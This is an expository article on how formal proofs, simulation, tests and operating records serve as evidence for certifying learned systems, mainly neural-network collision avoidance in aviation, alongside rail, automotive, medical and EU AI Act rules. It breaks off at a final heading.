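# Formal proof and simulation evidence in the certification of machine-learning systems

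## Certification, learned systems and the kinds of safety evidence

Certification is the process by which a public body decides whether a product may enter service. Airliners need it to carry passengers, and trains and cars go through comparable approval in many countries. In aviation, the certifying authority is an agency such as the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) or the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). The company seeking approval, called the applicant, must supply the evidence. Authorities publish methods they will accept, called means of compliance, and an applicant may propose others.

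Some applicants now want approval for learned systems, which contain a component whose behaviour engineers have fitted to data and then frozen before use. The FAA's *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* separates these from systems that keep learning in operation, which it treats as a research topic. A developer can assess each frozen version in the same way before releasing it. The FAA still holds the developer responsible for how the component performs and for showing that this performance is acceptable.

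### How severity sets the target

Aviation authorities accept that equipment fails. They grade each "failure condition", a harmful state of the aircraft caused by one or more failures or errors, by the severity of its effects, and they require more severe conditions to be rarer. The scale below comes from the FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), which covers large transport aeroplanes. The last column gives the assurance level, a grade of development rigour, that usually goes with each class.

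| Class | Typical effect | Acceptable average probability per flight hour | Usual assurance level |
|---|---|---|---|
| No safety effect | Inconvenience | No requirement | E |
| Minor | Slightly smaller safety margins | About 1 in 1,000 (for reference only) | D |
| Major | Significantly smaller margins, possible injuries | About 1 in 100,000 | C |
| Hazardous | Serious or fatal injury to a few people | About 1 in 10 million | B |
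| Catastrophic | Multiple deaths, usually loss of the aircraft | About 1 in 1 billion | A |

EASA's *CS 25.1301 Function and installation*, part of the European specifications for large aeroplanes that also contains the main rule on system safety, gives the reasoning behind the last figure. Historically, operational and airframe-related causes led to about one serious accident per million flight hours, and aircraft systems accounted for roughly a tenth of those. A new design should do no worse, which allows one such accident per ten million hours from all systems together. EASA then assumes, arbitrarily by its own account, that an aircraft has about a hundred potentially catastrophic failure conditions, and divides the allowance equally among them. The resulting figure of one in a billion applies to a single failure condition and is an average over the whole life of every aircraft of the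 type.

A fleet of 1,000 aircraft that each fly 60,000 hours accumulates 60 million hours. A condition exactly at the limit would be expected to occur 0.06 times in that period, which fits the verbal definition of "extremely improbable" as not anticipated during the life of the fleet. If all hundred conditions were at the limit, the expected number of accidents would be six.

Meeting the numerical target is not enough. No single failure, however unlikely, is allowed to lead to a catastrophe. The FAA also generally considers a purely numerical analysis insufficient for the top class, because its inputs are uncertain.

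Severity also depends on what a component is for. *ML meets aerospace* (Luettig, Akhiat and Daw, 2024) describes a learned system that recognises which electrical device someone has plugged into an aircraft's wiring. Mistaking the colour of a cabin light does not affect safety, but if the system takes some other device for a light and powers it accordingly, it could start a fire, which the paper classes as catastrophic. The same approach would need Level D for cabin lighting and Level A for emergency lighting.

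### Why software has a grade and no measured rate

A failure rate makes sense for a pump or a circuit board because parts wear out and break at random, and manufacturers can count how often. Software does not wear out, but a mistake in it is present from the first flight and causes a failure whenever an input triggers it. How often that happens depends on the inputs the software receives in operation.

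Engineers traditionally caught such mistakes by testing a system exhaustively. The FAA still considers this suitable for simple systems, but complex ones may have states that nobody can list, or too many to test. For these, applicants rely on development assurance, which EASA's *Development Assurance Considerations in Product Certification* (2024) defines as all the planned and systematic work that gives adequate confidence that developers have found and corrected their errors. Its central activities are validation, which checks that the requirements are correct and complete, and verification, which checks that the product meets them.

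The link between the grade and the rate has been disputed. During a consultation on EASA's guidance, Airbus objected to treating the assignment of an assurance level as a safety objective in its own right. EASA partially accepted the comment but maintained that, for development errors, the objective "extremely improbable" translates into a level of confidence in the development process, such as Level A.

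The applicant thus shows that developers specified, wrote, reviewed and tested Level A software with the greatest rigour, and the authority infers that it probably contains no dangerous mistakes. Nobody measures a failure rate of one in a billion hours. The authority's inference draws on decades of experience with software that people design piece by piece.

### Collision avoidance: from tables to networks

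Much of the research on certifying learned systems uses aircraft collision avoidance as its example. Airliners carry equipment that detects another aircraft on a conflicting path and advises the pilots to climb or descend. The established system is TCAS II. Its intended successor, ACAS X, takes its advice from large tables that engineers compute in advance. The version for large crewed aircraft, ACAS Xa, gives vertical advice, and a version for uncrewed aircraft, ACAS Xu, also advises turns.

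To compute a table, engineers describe an encounter as a Markov decision process, a standard model of step-by-step decisions under chance. A state *s* records the geometry of the encounter and the previous advice, and an action *a* is one of the available advisories. A program gives every pair of state and advisory a score *Q*, starting from zero and repeating this update until the scores settle:

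Q(s, a) ← R(s, a) + γ · Σ T(s′ | s, a) · max Q(s′, a′)

Here R is a reward that penalises near collisions and unnecessary or erratic alerts, T is the probability that state s′ comes next, and γ is a discount factor that makes the process converge. The sum runs over all possible next states, and the maximum over the advisories available in each. In flight, the equipment looks up the current state and issues the advisory with the highest score.

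Christensen, Stefani and colleagues (2026), in *On the Applicability of Safety Nets*, put the raw output of such a computation at hundreds of gigabytes. Even a horizontal table thinned out by a factor of about 180 takes more than 2 GB, which is too large for the 512 MB of memory in a current flight management computer. Researchers have therefore trained neural networks to reproduce the tables. Each unit in these networks takes a weighted sum of the previous layer's outputs, adds a constant and replaces any negative result with zero. Training adjusts the weights until the network's outputs are close to the scores in the table.

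The ACAS X tables come from optimisation over a model that engineers wrote by hand, although the FAA's roadmap cites ACAS X as a case of machine learning already in use. A network that imitates one of these tables does count as a learned component, because its weights are fitted to data.

In *Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, Julian and Kochenderfer (2019) released VerticalCAS and HorizontalCAS, two simplified open-source stand-ins for ACAS X, parts of which were not public at the time. Both are meant to prevent near mid-air collisions. For VerticalCAS, this means two aircraft being less than 100 feet apart vertically and 500 feet horizontally at the same time.

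VerticalCAS advises one aircraft, the "ownship", about a single intruder. It consists of nine networks, one for each advisory that the pilot may have received a second earlier. Each takes three inputs:

- the intruder's altitude relative to the ownship
- the ownship's vertical speed
- the number of seconds until the two aircraft lose horizontal separation

Each network produces nine scores, one per advisory. The mildest advisory, "clear of conflict", places no restriction on the pilot. Others forbid climbing or descending, or call for a climb or descent of at least 1,500 feet per minute. The most urgent call for the pilot to strengthen a manoeuvre to at least 1,500 or 2,500 feet per minute. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) describes the version now used as a benchmark for verification tools, in which each network has five hidden layers of 20 units. Julian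 and Kochenderfer's original had 25 units per layer.

With those original networks, Julian and Kochenderfer cut the storage from 1.22 GB to 103 KB. Part of the saving has little to do with learning, because the networks assume that the intruder flies level and so leave out its vertical speed, for which the table covers 39 values. The networks gave the same advisory as the table 94.9% of the time. HorizontalCAS uses 40 networks to choose among five advisories, four of them turns, and matched its table 97.9% of the time.

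### Four kinds of evidence

VerticalCAS departs from its table about one time in twenty. To judge whether that is dangerous, an applicant needs a specification, a precise statement of what the system must or must not do. One natural candidate, used by Christensen and colleagues, is that the networks always give the table's advisory. Another is that no near mid-air collision ever happens. A network can violate the first and still satisfy the second, since many disagreements with the table are harmless. A perfect copy of the table could also still permit a rare near mid-air collision, because the table's makers balanced the risk of collision against the nuisance of alerts.

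The applicant must also state the operational design domain, the range of conditions in which the system is meant to work. For the VerticalCAS table, this domain includes relative altitudes up to 8,000 feet above or below, vertical speeds up to 6,000 feet per minute and a horizon of 40 seconds.

Evidence that the system meets its specification within that domain can take four forms. A formal proof shows mathematically that a model of the system meets the specification for every input in a stated set. Simulation runs a model through chosen or random cases cheaply and safely, but the results are reliable only to the extent that the model resembles the real system. A physical test uses the real equipment. EASA, writing about flight-deck equipment, calls flight testing the most realistic environment but the one with the least control over conditions, and some conditions of interest are too dangerous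 to fly in. An operating record comes from actual service. The FAA lets applicants cite comparable experience on other aircraft to show that equipment functions properly, provided they show that the experience is valid for the new installation.

Unlike the other kinds of evidence, a proof of collision avoidance establishes that every encounter in the domain ends safely. A simulation or test campaign establishes this only for the encounters that were tried. Altitudes and speeds vary continuously, so the domain contains infinitely many encounters, and no finite number of safe results implies that all of them end safely. Julian and Kochenderfer likewise note that simulations in their own field check a finite number of encounters and cannot guarantee the outcome of all possible ones.

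Sampled evidence instead supports a claim about how often failures occur. If testers sampled encounters as they would arise in service and saw no failures, the failure rate is probably below some bound. For the rarest conditions, the main difficulty is the number of test hours needed to reach a useful bound.

Exhaustive testing can amount to proof when the set of states is finite. The VerticalCAS table, for example, has 36.4 million states, and a computer can check every one. But a real aircraft is nearly always between two entries, so Christensen and colleagues distinguish agreement on the grid from agreement over the continuous regions around it.

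A universal claim applies only within X and only to a model, which includes assumptions about how pilots respond. It is also hard to reconcile with a target expressed as a rate, because an authority tolerates a catastrophic condition once in a billion hours, whereas a proof has to cover every possible encounter, however improbable. For this reason, Julian and Kochenderfer assumed a narrower range of aircraft accelerations in their proofs than they had used to compute the table. Such a proof is certain only under its assumptions, so an applicant still has to argue that real pilots stay within the assumed range.

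### Why learned components strain the older approach

Conventional development assurance depends on engineers justifying each step of development by the one before it. They start from requirements for the aircraft, then derive requirements for each system and then for each piece of software. A reviewer can pick a line of code and ask which requirement it serves.

Machine learning breaks the chain from requirements to implementation at its lowest level, because training sets all of a network's adjustable numbers together. One VerticalCAS network with five layers of 20 units has 1,949 of these numbers, and no engineer can say which requirement accounts for the value of any one of them. The FAA describes the problem this way and concludes that existing guidance on software and complex hardware is not adequate for learned components. Learning also makes failure analysis harder. Engineers normally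 list the ways a part can go wrong and trace the consequences, but they may be unable to identify a learned component's anomalous behaviour in advance.

Code coverage, the share of a program that its tests execute, also loses much of its value. In ordinary software, separate pieces of code usually handle separate situations, so a line that no test reaches points to a missing test or an unneeded function. The program that evaluates a neural network is a short loop of multiplications, additions and comparisons with zero. A few test inputs are enough to run every line, but they show almost nothing about the advice the network would give for other inputs, because that depends on the weights. Measuring coverage by units instead of lines does not solve the problem. Each of the 100 hidden units can be active or at zero, which gives 2¹⁰⁰ conceivable patterns, or about 10³⁰. With only three input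 variables, the network can produce only a small fraction of these patterns, but there may still be far too many to test one by one.

Luettig and colleagues attribute the mismatch with current standards partly to these limits on inspecting a program's interior, and partly to the use of data to specify a learned component's behaviour. Collision avoidance is an unusually easy case on the second point, because its networks are tiny and the table supplies a correct answer for every state on the grid. A network that detects runways in camera images has no such table. Its developers have labelled pictures, and must argue that these represent every approach the aircraft will fly.

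## What certification rules ask for

The rules for aircraft and trains include formal proof as one method among several, and regulators of cars and medical devices rely mainly on other evidence. Papers on verifying neural networks often start from the premise that certifying authorities demand proof. A stronger version of this premise is that EASA requires every output of a learned component to be correct. Neither version matches what the authorities have published.

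### Conventional aviation software

Nearly all suppliers of airborne software follow DO-178C, a standard that the US body RTCA issued in 2011 and the European body EUROCAE published in parallel as ED-12C. The FAA and EASA both recognise it as a means of compliance, though it is not law. It consists mainly of objectives, and their number rises with the assurance level, from 26 at Level D to 71 at Level A. For 30 of the Level A objectives, someone other than the person who did the work must check it.

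Many of the objectives concern plans, reviews and records. Engineers derive their tests from the requirements and include both normal and abnormal inputs. They then measure code coverage. At Level C, the tests must run every statement, and at Level B, they must also make every decision come out both true and false. At Level A, engineers must also show that each condition within a decision can change the result on its own. If a program acts only when three conditions all hold, four tests are enough to show this, whereas testing every combination would take eight. The rules do not require engineers to show that the program is correct for every input.

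DO-333, a supplement to the software standard DO-178C, lets an applicant replace some reviews and tests with mathematical analysis. The method must be sound, meaning it never reports a false property as proved, and the applicant must justify every assumption in the analysis. Some tests on the real processor are still required, because a proof about a program does not cover the hardware that runs it. Airbus had already replaced some unit tests with proofs for the A380 under the previous edition, DO-178B.

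For a neural network, an applicant could use DO-333 to prove that the program multiplies and adds the weights correctly. That proof would not show whether the weights produce good advice. EASA and the FAA both treat these as separate problems. EASA expects existing software guidance to cover most of the work of turning a trained model into code, with some additions for matters such as memory management, and the FAA calls this step "entirely traditional". The training that comes before it needs new guidance.

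### EASA's objectives for learning

EASA's most detailed published guidance on machine learning is Issue 2 of its Concept Paper, *Guidance for Level 1 & 2 machine learning applications*, from March 2024. A Level 1 system assists a person, and a Level 2 system can act by itself under a person's oversight. These levels are separate from the assurance levels A to E.

Engineers usually draw conventional development as a V, with requirements down one side and verification up the other. EASA joins two Vs into a W for machine learning. In the first V, the applicant gathers and checks data, sets the training method, trains the model and verifies it. In the second V, engineers convert the trained model into software or hardware for the aircraft and verify it again, because conversion can change its behaviour, for example by rounding the weights. The applicant then reviews the evidence on data and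 learning to confirm that it is complete.

Many of the requirements concern the data. For simple operating parameters such as altitude, EASA suggests dividing each range into intervals, so that the domain is split into boxes, and counting the data points in each box. This method does not work for camera images, because nobody can list every possible background. EASA's research project on approving machine learning, MLEAP, concluded that the completeness of the data has to be assessed case by case, with several methods and a great deal of expert judgement.

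For safety-related uses, the final test data must share no points with the training data and should ideally come from the real world. As an exception, EASA allows the test data for a surrogate model, which imitates another model, to come entirely from the original model if that model is accurate enough. The VerticalCAS networks, which imitate a table, would probably qualify for this exception, but a runway detector would not.

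The objectives below, all from the first V, bear most directly on the question of proof.

| Objective | What the applicant must do | Evidence that EASA anticipates |
|---|---|---|
| LM-04 | Give numerical bounds on how far performance on unseen data may differ from performance in development | Statistical learning theory, or bounds from a large test set |
| LM-09 | Measure the trained model's performance | Results on the test data, passed on to the safety assessment |
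| LM-10 | Verify the model's behaviour against its requirements | Tests derived from the requirements |
| LM-11 | Analyse the stability of the learning algorithm | Study of how changes in training data or random starting values affect the result |
| LM-12 | Verify the stability of the trained model throughout its domain | Cases with disturbed inputs, such as sensor noise |
| LM-13 | Verify the model's robustness in adverse conditions | Test cases, some of them adversarial or outside the domain, with formal methods as a promising addition |
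| LM-14 | Check the bounds given under LM-04 | Results on the test data |

EASA's LM-04 calls for a bound stating that, with a chosen probability, the gap between the error measured in development and the error in operation stays below a chosen tolerance. This suggests that EASA does not expect fully correct outputs, since an authority that accepted no errors would have no use for such a bound. EASA also acknowledges that the bounds available for large networks are often too loose to help unless the applicant has an unreasonable amount of training data. Until theory improves, it points applicants to bounds they can calculate from a separate, large test set.

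EASA uses its firmest language in the paper for testing. It recommends testing the trained model against its requirements, and calls such tests "necessary" once engineers have built the model into the aircraft's equipment. Engineers must then run the tests at least on the target hardware and afterwards within the wider subsystem, with realistic connections to the sensors.

The applicant must also confirm that the evaluation covers all pairs of the parameters that define the operational design domain. If ten parameters describe the domain and engineers divide each into five ranges, there are 45 pairs of parameters with 25 combinations each, or 1,125 combinations to cover. A single test can cover 45 of them. Covering every combination of all ten parameters would take nearly ten million tests. A failure that needs three particular conditions at once, such as low sun, a wet runway and a steep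 approach, could go undetected even if the tests cover every pair.

Under LM-13, EASA describes formal methods as "a promising MOC" (means of compliance) but adds that in current research they "appear to be limited to local evaluations". A local evaluation takes one input, such as a photograph of a runway, and proves that no disturbance up to a given size changes the network's answer. The proof covers only that photograph and its near copies, not a different runway or different weather, so an applicant who proved this for ten thousand photographs would still need a statistical argument about all the others.

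EASA's description fits large networks better than small ones. Julian and Kochenderfer's proofs for the VerticalCAS networks covered whole ranges of encounters in 2019, five years before EASA's paper. Those networks have three inputs each, whereas a network that processes camera images has thousands or millions.

EASA's suggested use of formal tools under LM-13 is also more modest than certifying that a model is safe. An optimisation program searches for inputs that make the model fail, and engineers add any it finds to the training data and retrain. This improves the model even without a proof that no such inputs remain.

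EASA comes closest to requiring formal methods in objective IMP-06, in the second V. The applicant must verify that converting the trained model has not damaged its properties. EASA expects "specific verification methods" to be necessary and gives formal methods as an example. Earlier in the same chapter, it mentions other options, such as running the same test data through both versions and comparing the results. Meeting this objective does not show that the network is safe, because a converted network that perfectly matches the trained one also repeats all its mistakes.

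### What ForMuLA found

Before publishing Issue 2 of its Concept Paper, EASA worked with the equipment maker Collins Aerospace on ForMuLA, a project on where formal methods could support the approval of machine-learning systems. The project reported in April 2023. According to EASA's summary, formal methods can help assess a model's stability, robustness and compliance with intended behaviour, all of which correspond to objectives in the Concept Paper.

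The project tried this on an industrial deep-learning model that estimates the remaining useful life of mechanical bearings in airborne equipment. Formal methods and supporting statistical techniques contributed evidence on both data quality and the model itself. Maintenance staff use the estimates on the ground, so a wrong estimate does not directly affect control of the aircraft. The trial therefore supports using formal methods as part of an approval, but it offers little guidance on how far an authority would accept them for a critical flight function. EASA and Collins also concluded that the tools need further development before they can handle larger models and inputs with many dimensions.

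An applicant who wants to rely on proof still has to persuade EASA that the method suits the objective. *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026) notes that regulators have issued no guidelines on which tools and methods to use to meet EASA's objectives on the operational design domain. This leaves applicants free to choose, but they cannot know in advance which evidence will be enough.

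### Where the aviation rules stand

The Concept Paper is not legally binding, but an authority can make its content binding in a particular project through a special condition, an extra requirement for a design feature that existing rules do not cover. EASA reported in its AI Roadmap 2.0 (May 2023) that it was already applying its first concept papers this way. The UK CAA's *Trustworthiness of Machine Learning Based Systems* is also a special condition. It draws on EASA's framework, and its rationale is that existing specifications for smaller aeroplanes do not adequately cover learned components.

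On 10 November 2025, EASA published Notice of Proposed Amendment 2025-07, which contains general specifications for trustworthy AI across aviation. According to AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*, the comment period closed in March 2026, and EASA had not yet published its responses in September. A planned second proposal would connect the general specifications to particular areas of aviation.

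In the Halldale trade article *Navigating the Runway*, EASA explains that the proposal bars learned systems from learning in operation and initially limits how critical their functions may be. If the limit on criticality remains after consultation, it will matter more to applicants than any preference about evidence, because it would keep learned systems out of the most critical functions for now, whatever proofs their makers could offer.

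EASA (2026) released Proposed Issue 03 of the Concept Paper on 3 June and took comments until 12 August. The new issue extends the guidance to reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error, and to symbolic AI, which reasons from explicitly stated knowledge. It also covers "Level 3" systems, which operate with a remote human supervisor or no human supervisor.

*When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), a blog post on the opening chapters of Issue 03, reports that EASA acknowledges nobody can exhaustively verify a learned system, because there are too many possible inputs. EASA aims to bound and manage the remaining uncertainty, chiefly by stating exactly which conditions the system is designed for. If the post describes the draft accurately, EASA has now explicitly rejected the premise that it requires fully correct outputs.

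In its 2024 roadmap, the FAA also doubts that a single guideline naming one necessary type of evidence for all AI would be "feasible, usable, or appropriate". It prefers to agree criteria with each applicant in project-specific issue papers, beginning with less critical functions. The roadmap discusses formal methods mainly as a research topic, in a programme that also covers testing, runtime monitors and an argument-based approach developed with NASA.

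In the roadmap, the FAA planned to draft a policy statement telling applicants to disclose their use of AI early and a memo listing points for discussion, both by the end of 2024. It scheduled papers recording stable policy on particular uses for early 2026, but gave no date for the advisory circulars that would set out general means of compliance. On 28 September 2026, the FAA's *Aircraft Certification Service (AIR) Draft Policy Open for Comment* listed no drafts on any subject. The roadmap estimated three to five years for harmonised methods for highly critical systems, which means 2027 at the earliest.

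Industry is writing a standard that both authorities could recognise, as they recognised DO-178C. Its title begins *Development and Assurance Guidelines*, and it will be numbered ED-324 in Europe and ARP6983 in the United States. The joint committee responsible, SAE G-34/EUROCAE WG-114 (2025), was aiming for June 2026. In that month, ELISA's *AI-based Tooling* (2026), workshop slides from a project on using Linux in safety-critical systems, gave the planned date as the end of 2026.

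Until the standard is published and the authorities endorse it, an applicant who wants to sell in both Europe and the United States may have to agree on its evidence with each authority separately. *Finding Common Ground For Airborne Machine Learning Certification* (2025) describes the American and European policies as complementary but still different.

### Trains, cars, medical devices and the EU AI Act

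Rail standards come closest to requiring formal proof. EN 50128, the European standard for railway control software, grades functions by safety integrity level, the counterpart of an assurance level, with 4 the most demanding. Its tables rate development techniques for each level. Formal proof is rated "highly recommended" for verification at levels 3 and 4, so a supplier that omits it has to justify what it does instead. EN 50716, which replaced EN 50128 in 2023, also grades techniques by level.

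Railway engineers have long experience with such proofs. For the driverless Line 14 of the Paris Métro, which opened in 1998, developers proved that the safety-critical software met its specification. Signalling suits formal proof because its main rules are easy to state exactly (for example, two trains must never occupy the same section of track) and the software works with a finite set of signals and switches. A system that detects people on the line from camera images has no comparable specification. EN 50128 mentions artificial intelligence only as a technique for correcting faults, and rates it "not recommended" at levels 1 to 4.

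The main new rule for cars is the UN regulation on automated driving systems, which governments adopted on 24 June 2026. It requires an audit of the manufacturer's safety management, a safety case, tests on tracks and public roads, and monitoring after the vehicle enters service. Manufacturers may use simulation if they can show that it is credible. Approval does not require formal proof. Industry standards provide some of the engineering detail. They include ISO/PAS 8800 (2024), on AI in road vehicles, and the draft ISO 22440, on AI and functional safety, both listed by ELISA.

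The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) bases its decisions about medical devices on statistical evidence from patients and tests. For the riskiest devices, a manufacturer must give reasonable assurance of safety and effectiveness, usually with clinical data. Most AI-enabled devices take an easier route, in which the manufacturer shows that the product is substantially equivalent to one already on the market. Manufacturers can also agree a plan for future changes with the FDA, which lets them update a model within set limits without a new application. A proof that a network classifies slightly altered scans consistently would not show whether its diagnoses are right.

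The EU AI Act, which applies across industries, requires high-risk systems to achieve an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity and to maintain it throughout their life (Article 15). Providers must declare the accuracy they have measured. Article 9 requires them to test against metrics and "probabilistic thresholds" chosen beforehand, which presupposes that some errors will remain.

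Under a 2026 amendment, these duties will apply from 2 December 2027 to the high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that other EU safety laws already regulate (European Parliament, *AI Act*, 2025, a timeline updated in October 2026). By October 2026, the European standards bodies had published only the quality management standard out of the harmonised standards meant to support these duties. Providers who follow such a standard are presumed to comply, so the missing standards could still give formal methods a larger role.

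Article 15 applies to aircraft only indirectly. Under Article 108, the EU must take the Act's requirements for high-risk systems into account when it makes aviation rules, and EASA presents NPA 2025-07 as its response.

One international standard, ISO/IEC 24029-2 (2023), deals specifically with formal methods for neural networks. It explains how to use them to assess robustness, including how to state the property and the region of inputs over which it should hold. The standard is voluntary, but an applicant can cite it to show that a formal analysis follows recognised practice.

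| Rule or standard | Status of formal proof | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| DO-178C with DO-333, aviation software | Accepted in place of some reviews and tests | Reviews, tests from requirements, code coverage |
| EASA Concept Paper Issue 2 | Accepted in principle, and an example of the methods expected for checking a converted model | Data checks, tests, statistical bounds |
| FAA roadmap | Under research | Agreed project by project |
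| EN 50128, now EN 50716, rail software | Recommended, strongly so at the highest levels | Graded techniques, including tests |
| UN regulation on automated driving | Absent as a requirement | Audit, safety case, tests, monitoring in service |
| FDA device approval | Absent as a requirement | Clinical and test data, comparison with existing devices |
| EU AI Act, Articles 9 and 15 | Absent as a requirement | Tests against chosen metrics and thresholds |
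| ISO/IEC 24029-2 | Described as a method, voluntary | Formal analysis of robustness |

None of the rules in the table makes proof a general requirement. The strongest recommendation for proof is in a rail standard written for software that people design by hand.

### Why an authority might still prefer proof

An authority has several reasons to value a valid proof more highly than a long record of successful tests. One is that a proof also covers encounters too rare to turn up in any practical test programme.

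Another reason is that a single software fault can affect a whole fleet. Every aircraft of a type carries the same network, which responds in the same way to the same input, whereas two pilots rarely make the same mistake at the same moment. Installing a spare, the usual remedy, therefore gives less protection. If a hardware unit fails once in 100,000 hours, two units that fail independently will both fail in the same hour about once in ten billion hours. But if the fault is in a network, and both units run identical copies on the same sensor data, they will fail together once in 100,000 hours. Britain's air traffic control system failed this way in August 2023, when an unusual flight plan shut down the main flight-planning system and then its backup, which ran the same conventional software. A proof that covered the triggering input would rule out the fault in every copy.

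Proofs are also easier to audit in some ways. A reviewer can rerun a sound verifier on the same network and should get the same answer, but cannot feasibly repeat a flight-test campaign. In Halldale's article, the European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots, calls "black box" systems unsuitable for safety-critical uses if nobody can understand or trace how they reach decisions. A proof only partly addresses this complaint, because it can establish that a network never advises a descent in a certain region without explaining any of the weights. The reviewer still has to judge whether the specification captures the intended requirement and whether the assumptions hold in real flight, because checking the proof by computer settles neither question.

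The FAA observes that as automation takes over tasks from people, responsibility for safe operation shifts from the operator to the system's designer, and it insists that AI itself can never be accountable. A designer who has to answer for an accident is better served by an exact statement of what the system was guaranteed to do, and under which conditions, than by a high score on a test set. That statement can also count against the designer, because it shows which conditions the guarantee left out.

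The FAA intends to turn the criteria it agrees in early projects into general policy, so the evidence it accepts from the first applicant will shape what later applicants offer. Weak evidence that was adequate for one simple system could become the norm for harder ones. Authorities therefore have a reason to be strict at the beginning, and a proof makes a safer precedent than a judgement that a particular set of tests was large enough.

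These considerations favour strong evidence in general, but they favour proof only where someone can write down the right specification. The FAA attributes aviation's safety record to clear responsibilities, disciplined engineering, thorough testing and analysis, and managing risks in service, rather than to proof.

### When strict evidence keeps out a safer system

The main objection to such strictness is that it can lead to more deaths. If an authority withholds approval from a learned system for lack of evidence, the existing arrangement stays in place, and it may be more dangerous. Suppose one kind of fatal accident happens once in a million flights, and a learned warning system would prevent half of these while causing one new accident in every hundred million flights. Over ten million flights, it would prevent about five accidents and cause a tenth of one. Yet if each flight lasts an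 hour, it would cause accidents ten times as often as the rules allow for a single catastrophic failure condition.

Andrew Mitchell, head of training at the flight school FTE Jerez, says in Halldale's article that EASA does not expect to approve any system at Level 2 or the lower half of Level 3 before 2035.

EASA (2026) acknowledges that some applications of AI bring a demonstrable safety benefit, sometimes one that conventional methods could not achieve, but maintains that introducing the technology "cannot lower safety expectations". The example stipulated both rates, but in practice the benefit is much easier to measure than the harm, which strengthens EASA's case. Accidents that happen once in a million flights leave a record from which analysts can estimate how many the system would have prevented. The accidents that the system would cause are a hundred times rarer and of a kind that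 has never occurred before, so a developer who claims a net benefit has very little evidence of how much harm to subtract.

Both authorities have looked for ways to approve beneficial systems without giving up the targets. The FAA wants companies to gain experience where a failure does less harm. It thinks Level D may be enough on a small uncrewed aircraft, even for a system whose failure could lead to loss of control. *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* describes EASA's proposal in Issue 03 to lower the required assurance level by one grade for a system that demonstrably makes operations safer overall, subject to a special board's decision. Applicants could also gather data through "shadow operations" in real service.

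The reduction would never apply to the most catastrophic failure conditions, so it would not help the warning system in the example, whose failures kill people. Its developer would have to find better evidence that the harmful failures are rare, or change the design so that a network failure can no longer cause an accident.

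## Tests and operating records

A developer can support the claim that a learned system rarely fails by running it for a long time and counting its failures. The best possible result is no failures, and a short calculation shows why even that can support modest safety targets but rarely the strictest ones.

### What a failure-free run proves

Suppose that a system fails at a constant average rate of λ per hour, and that what happens in one hour does not affect the next. The probability of running for t hours without a failure is then e^(−λt). This probability falls to 5% when λt reaches about 3 (more exactly, the natural logarithm of 20). A tester who has seen no failures in t hours can therefore conclude, with 95% confidence, that

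λ ≤ 3/t

The 95% confidence level is a property of the test method. It means that if the true failure rate were above the bound, fewer than one test campaign in twenty would finish without a failure.

| Target failure rate per hour | Failure-free hours needed | One unit running continuously | 10,000 aircraft, each flying 3,000 hours a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 4 months | Under an hour |
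| 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 | 34 years | 4 days |
| 1 in 10 million | 30 million | 3,400 years | 1 year |
| 1 in 1 billion | 3 billion | 342,000 years | 100 years |

A few dozen test units could reach the second target in about a year. The last target requires 3 billion hours without a failure at 95% confidence. A very large fleet would need a century to fly that many, and the aircraft type would probably have been retired by then. Even 50% confidence requires 690 million hours. A single failure during the test raises the requirement at 95% confidence to 4.7 billion hours.

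Some learned components have failure-rate targets that are feasible to test. Pai (2025), in *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance*, analyses a network that looks for "No Entry" signs at airports and warns the crew when the aircraft is approaching a restricted area. The pilots are still responsible for seeing the signs, so the safety assessment rates a missing alert as minor and allows the learned component to cause about two such failures in 10,000 flights. By the same arithmetic, 15,000 flights without a failure would support that figure.

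### Attempts to get round the bound

Two 1993 papers on conventional software examined whether developers could avoid the consequences of this arithmetic. Their statistical arguments apply equally to a trained network.

Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, treat software failures as random events, because the inputs that trigger them arrive unpredictably. If each input causes a failure with probability p, and the program handles K inputs an hour, the probability of at least one failure in t hours is

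1 − (1 − p)^(Kt) ≈ 1 − e^(−Kpt)

This is the constant-rate model with λ = Kp. Butler and Finelli apply it to a flight control program that reads its inputs ten times a second and may fail on at most one ten-hour flight in a billion. The probability of failure per input must then be below about 3 in 10¹⁵. A single unit that just met this target would run for more than a million years, on average, before its first failure. With 10,000 units on test, the first failure would still take 114 years on average.

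Developers normally fix the faults they find, so Butler and Finelli tried extrapolating from the improvement, using data from an earlier experiment on six programs. In one program, the probability of failure per input fell from 98% to less than 0.1% as programmers removed the first six bugs. If the trend continued, the program would reach the target after 23 removals, but finding the last of these bugs would take about 340,000 years of running time. For the other five programs, the figure ranged from 45,000 to 680,000 years.

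Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, found diminishing returns in test data from a command and control system. Testers needed nearly twelve times as much running time to raise the estimated average time between failures by a factor of 3.7. Bugs that cause frequent failures show up early, leaving bugs that each add little to the failure rate and take a long time to find. In some large systems, about a third of the faults caused an error only once in 5,000 years of execution.

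Another idea is to have separate teams write several versions of a program and let the versions vote. If three versions each fail independently on one input in a million, two of them will fail on the same input only about three times in a trillion. Experiments have contradicted the assumption of independence. In one, described by Butler and Finelli, John Knight and Nancy Leveson ran 27 versions of a program on a million inputs and found far more simultaneous failures than independence would predict. One reason, according to Littlewood and Strigini, is that some inputs are difficult for everyone. The same is likely to hold for networks, since a photograph of a runway in fog is hard to interpret whichever team trained the network.

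Testing also cannot easily establish how often versions fail together. Suppose two versions each fail once in 100,000 hours. If their failures were independent, they would fail together about once in 10 billion hours. Even if they failed together once in 10 million hours, a hundred years of testing would probably reveal no joint failure.

Butler and Finelli find an exception for programs that make decisions rarely and run quickly. If a program makes one decision a day and a tester can check each decision in a tenth of a second, about 16 months of testing would be enough to reach the target. Flight control does not fit this exception. For such systems, Butler and Finelli see only two options, relaxing the reliability requirement or giving up on demonstrating it by experiment, and they find neither "very appealing". *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* (Ashmore,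 2014) argues that quantification is possible in at least one meaningful case, though unlikely to be practical in every case.

### Even odds of another clean run

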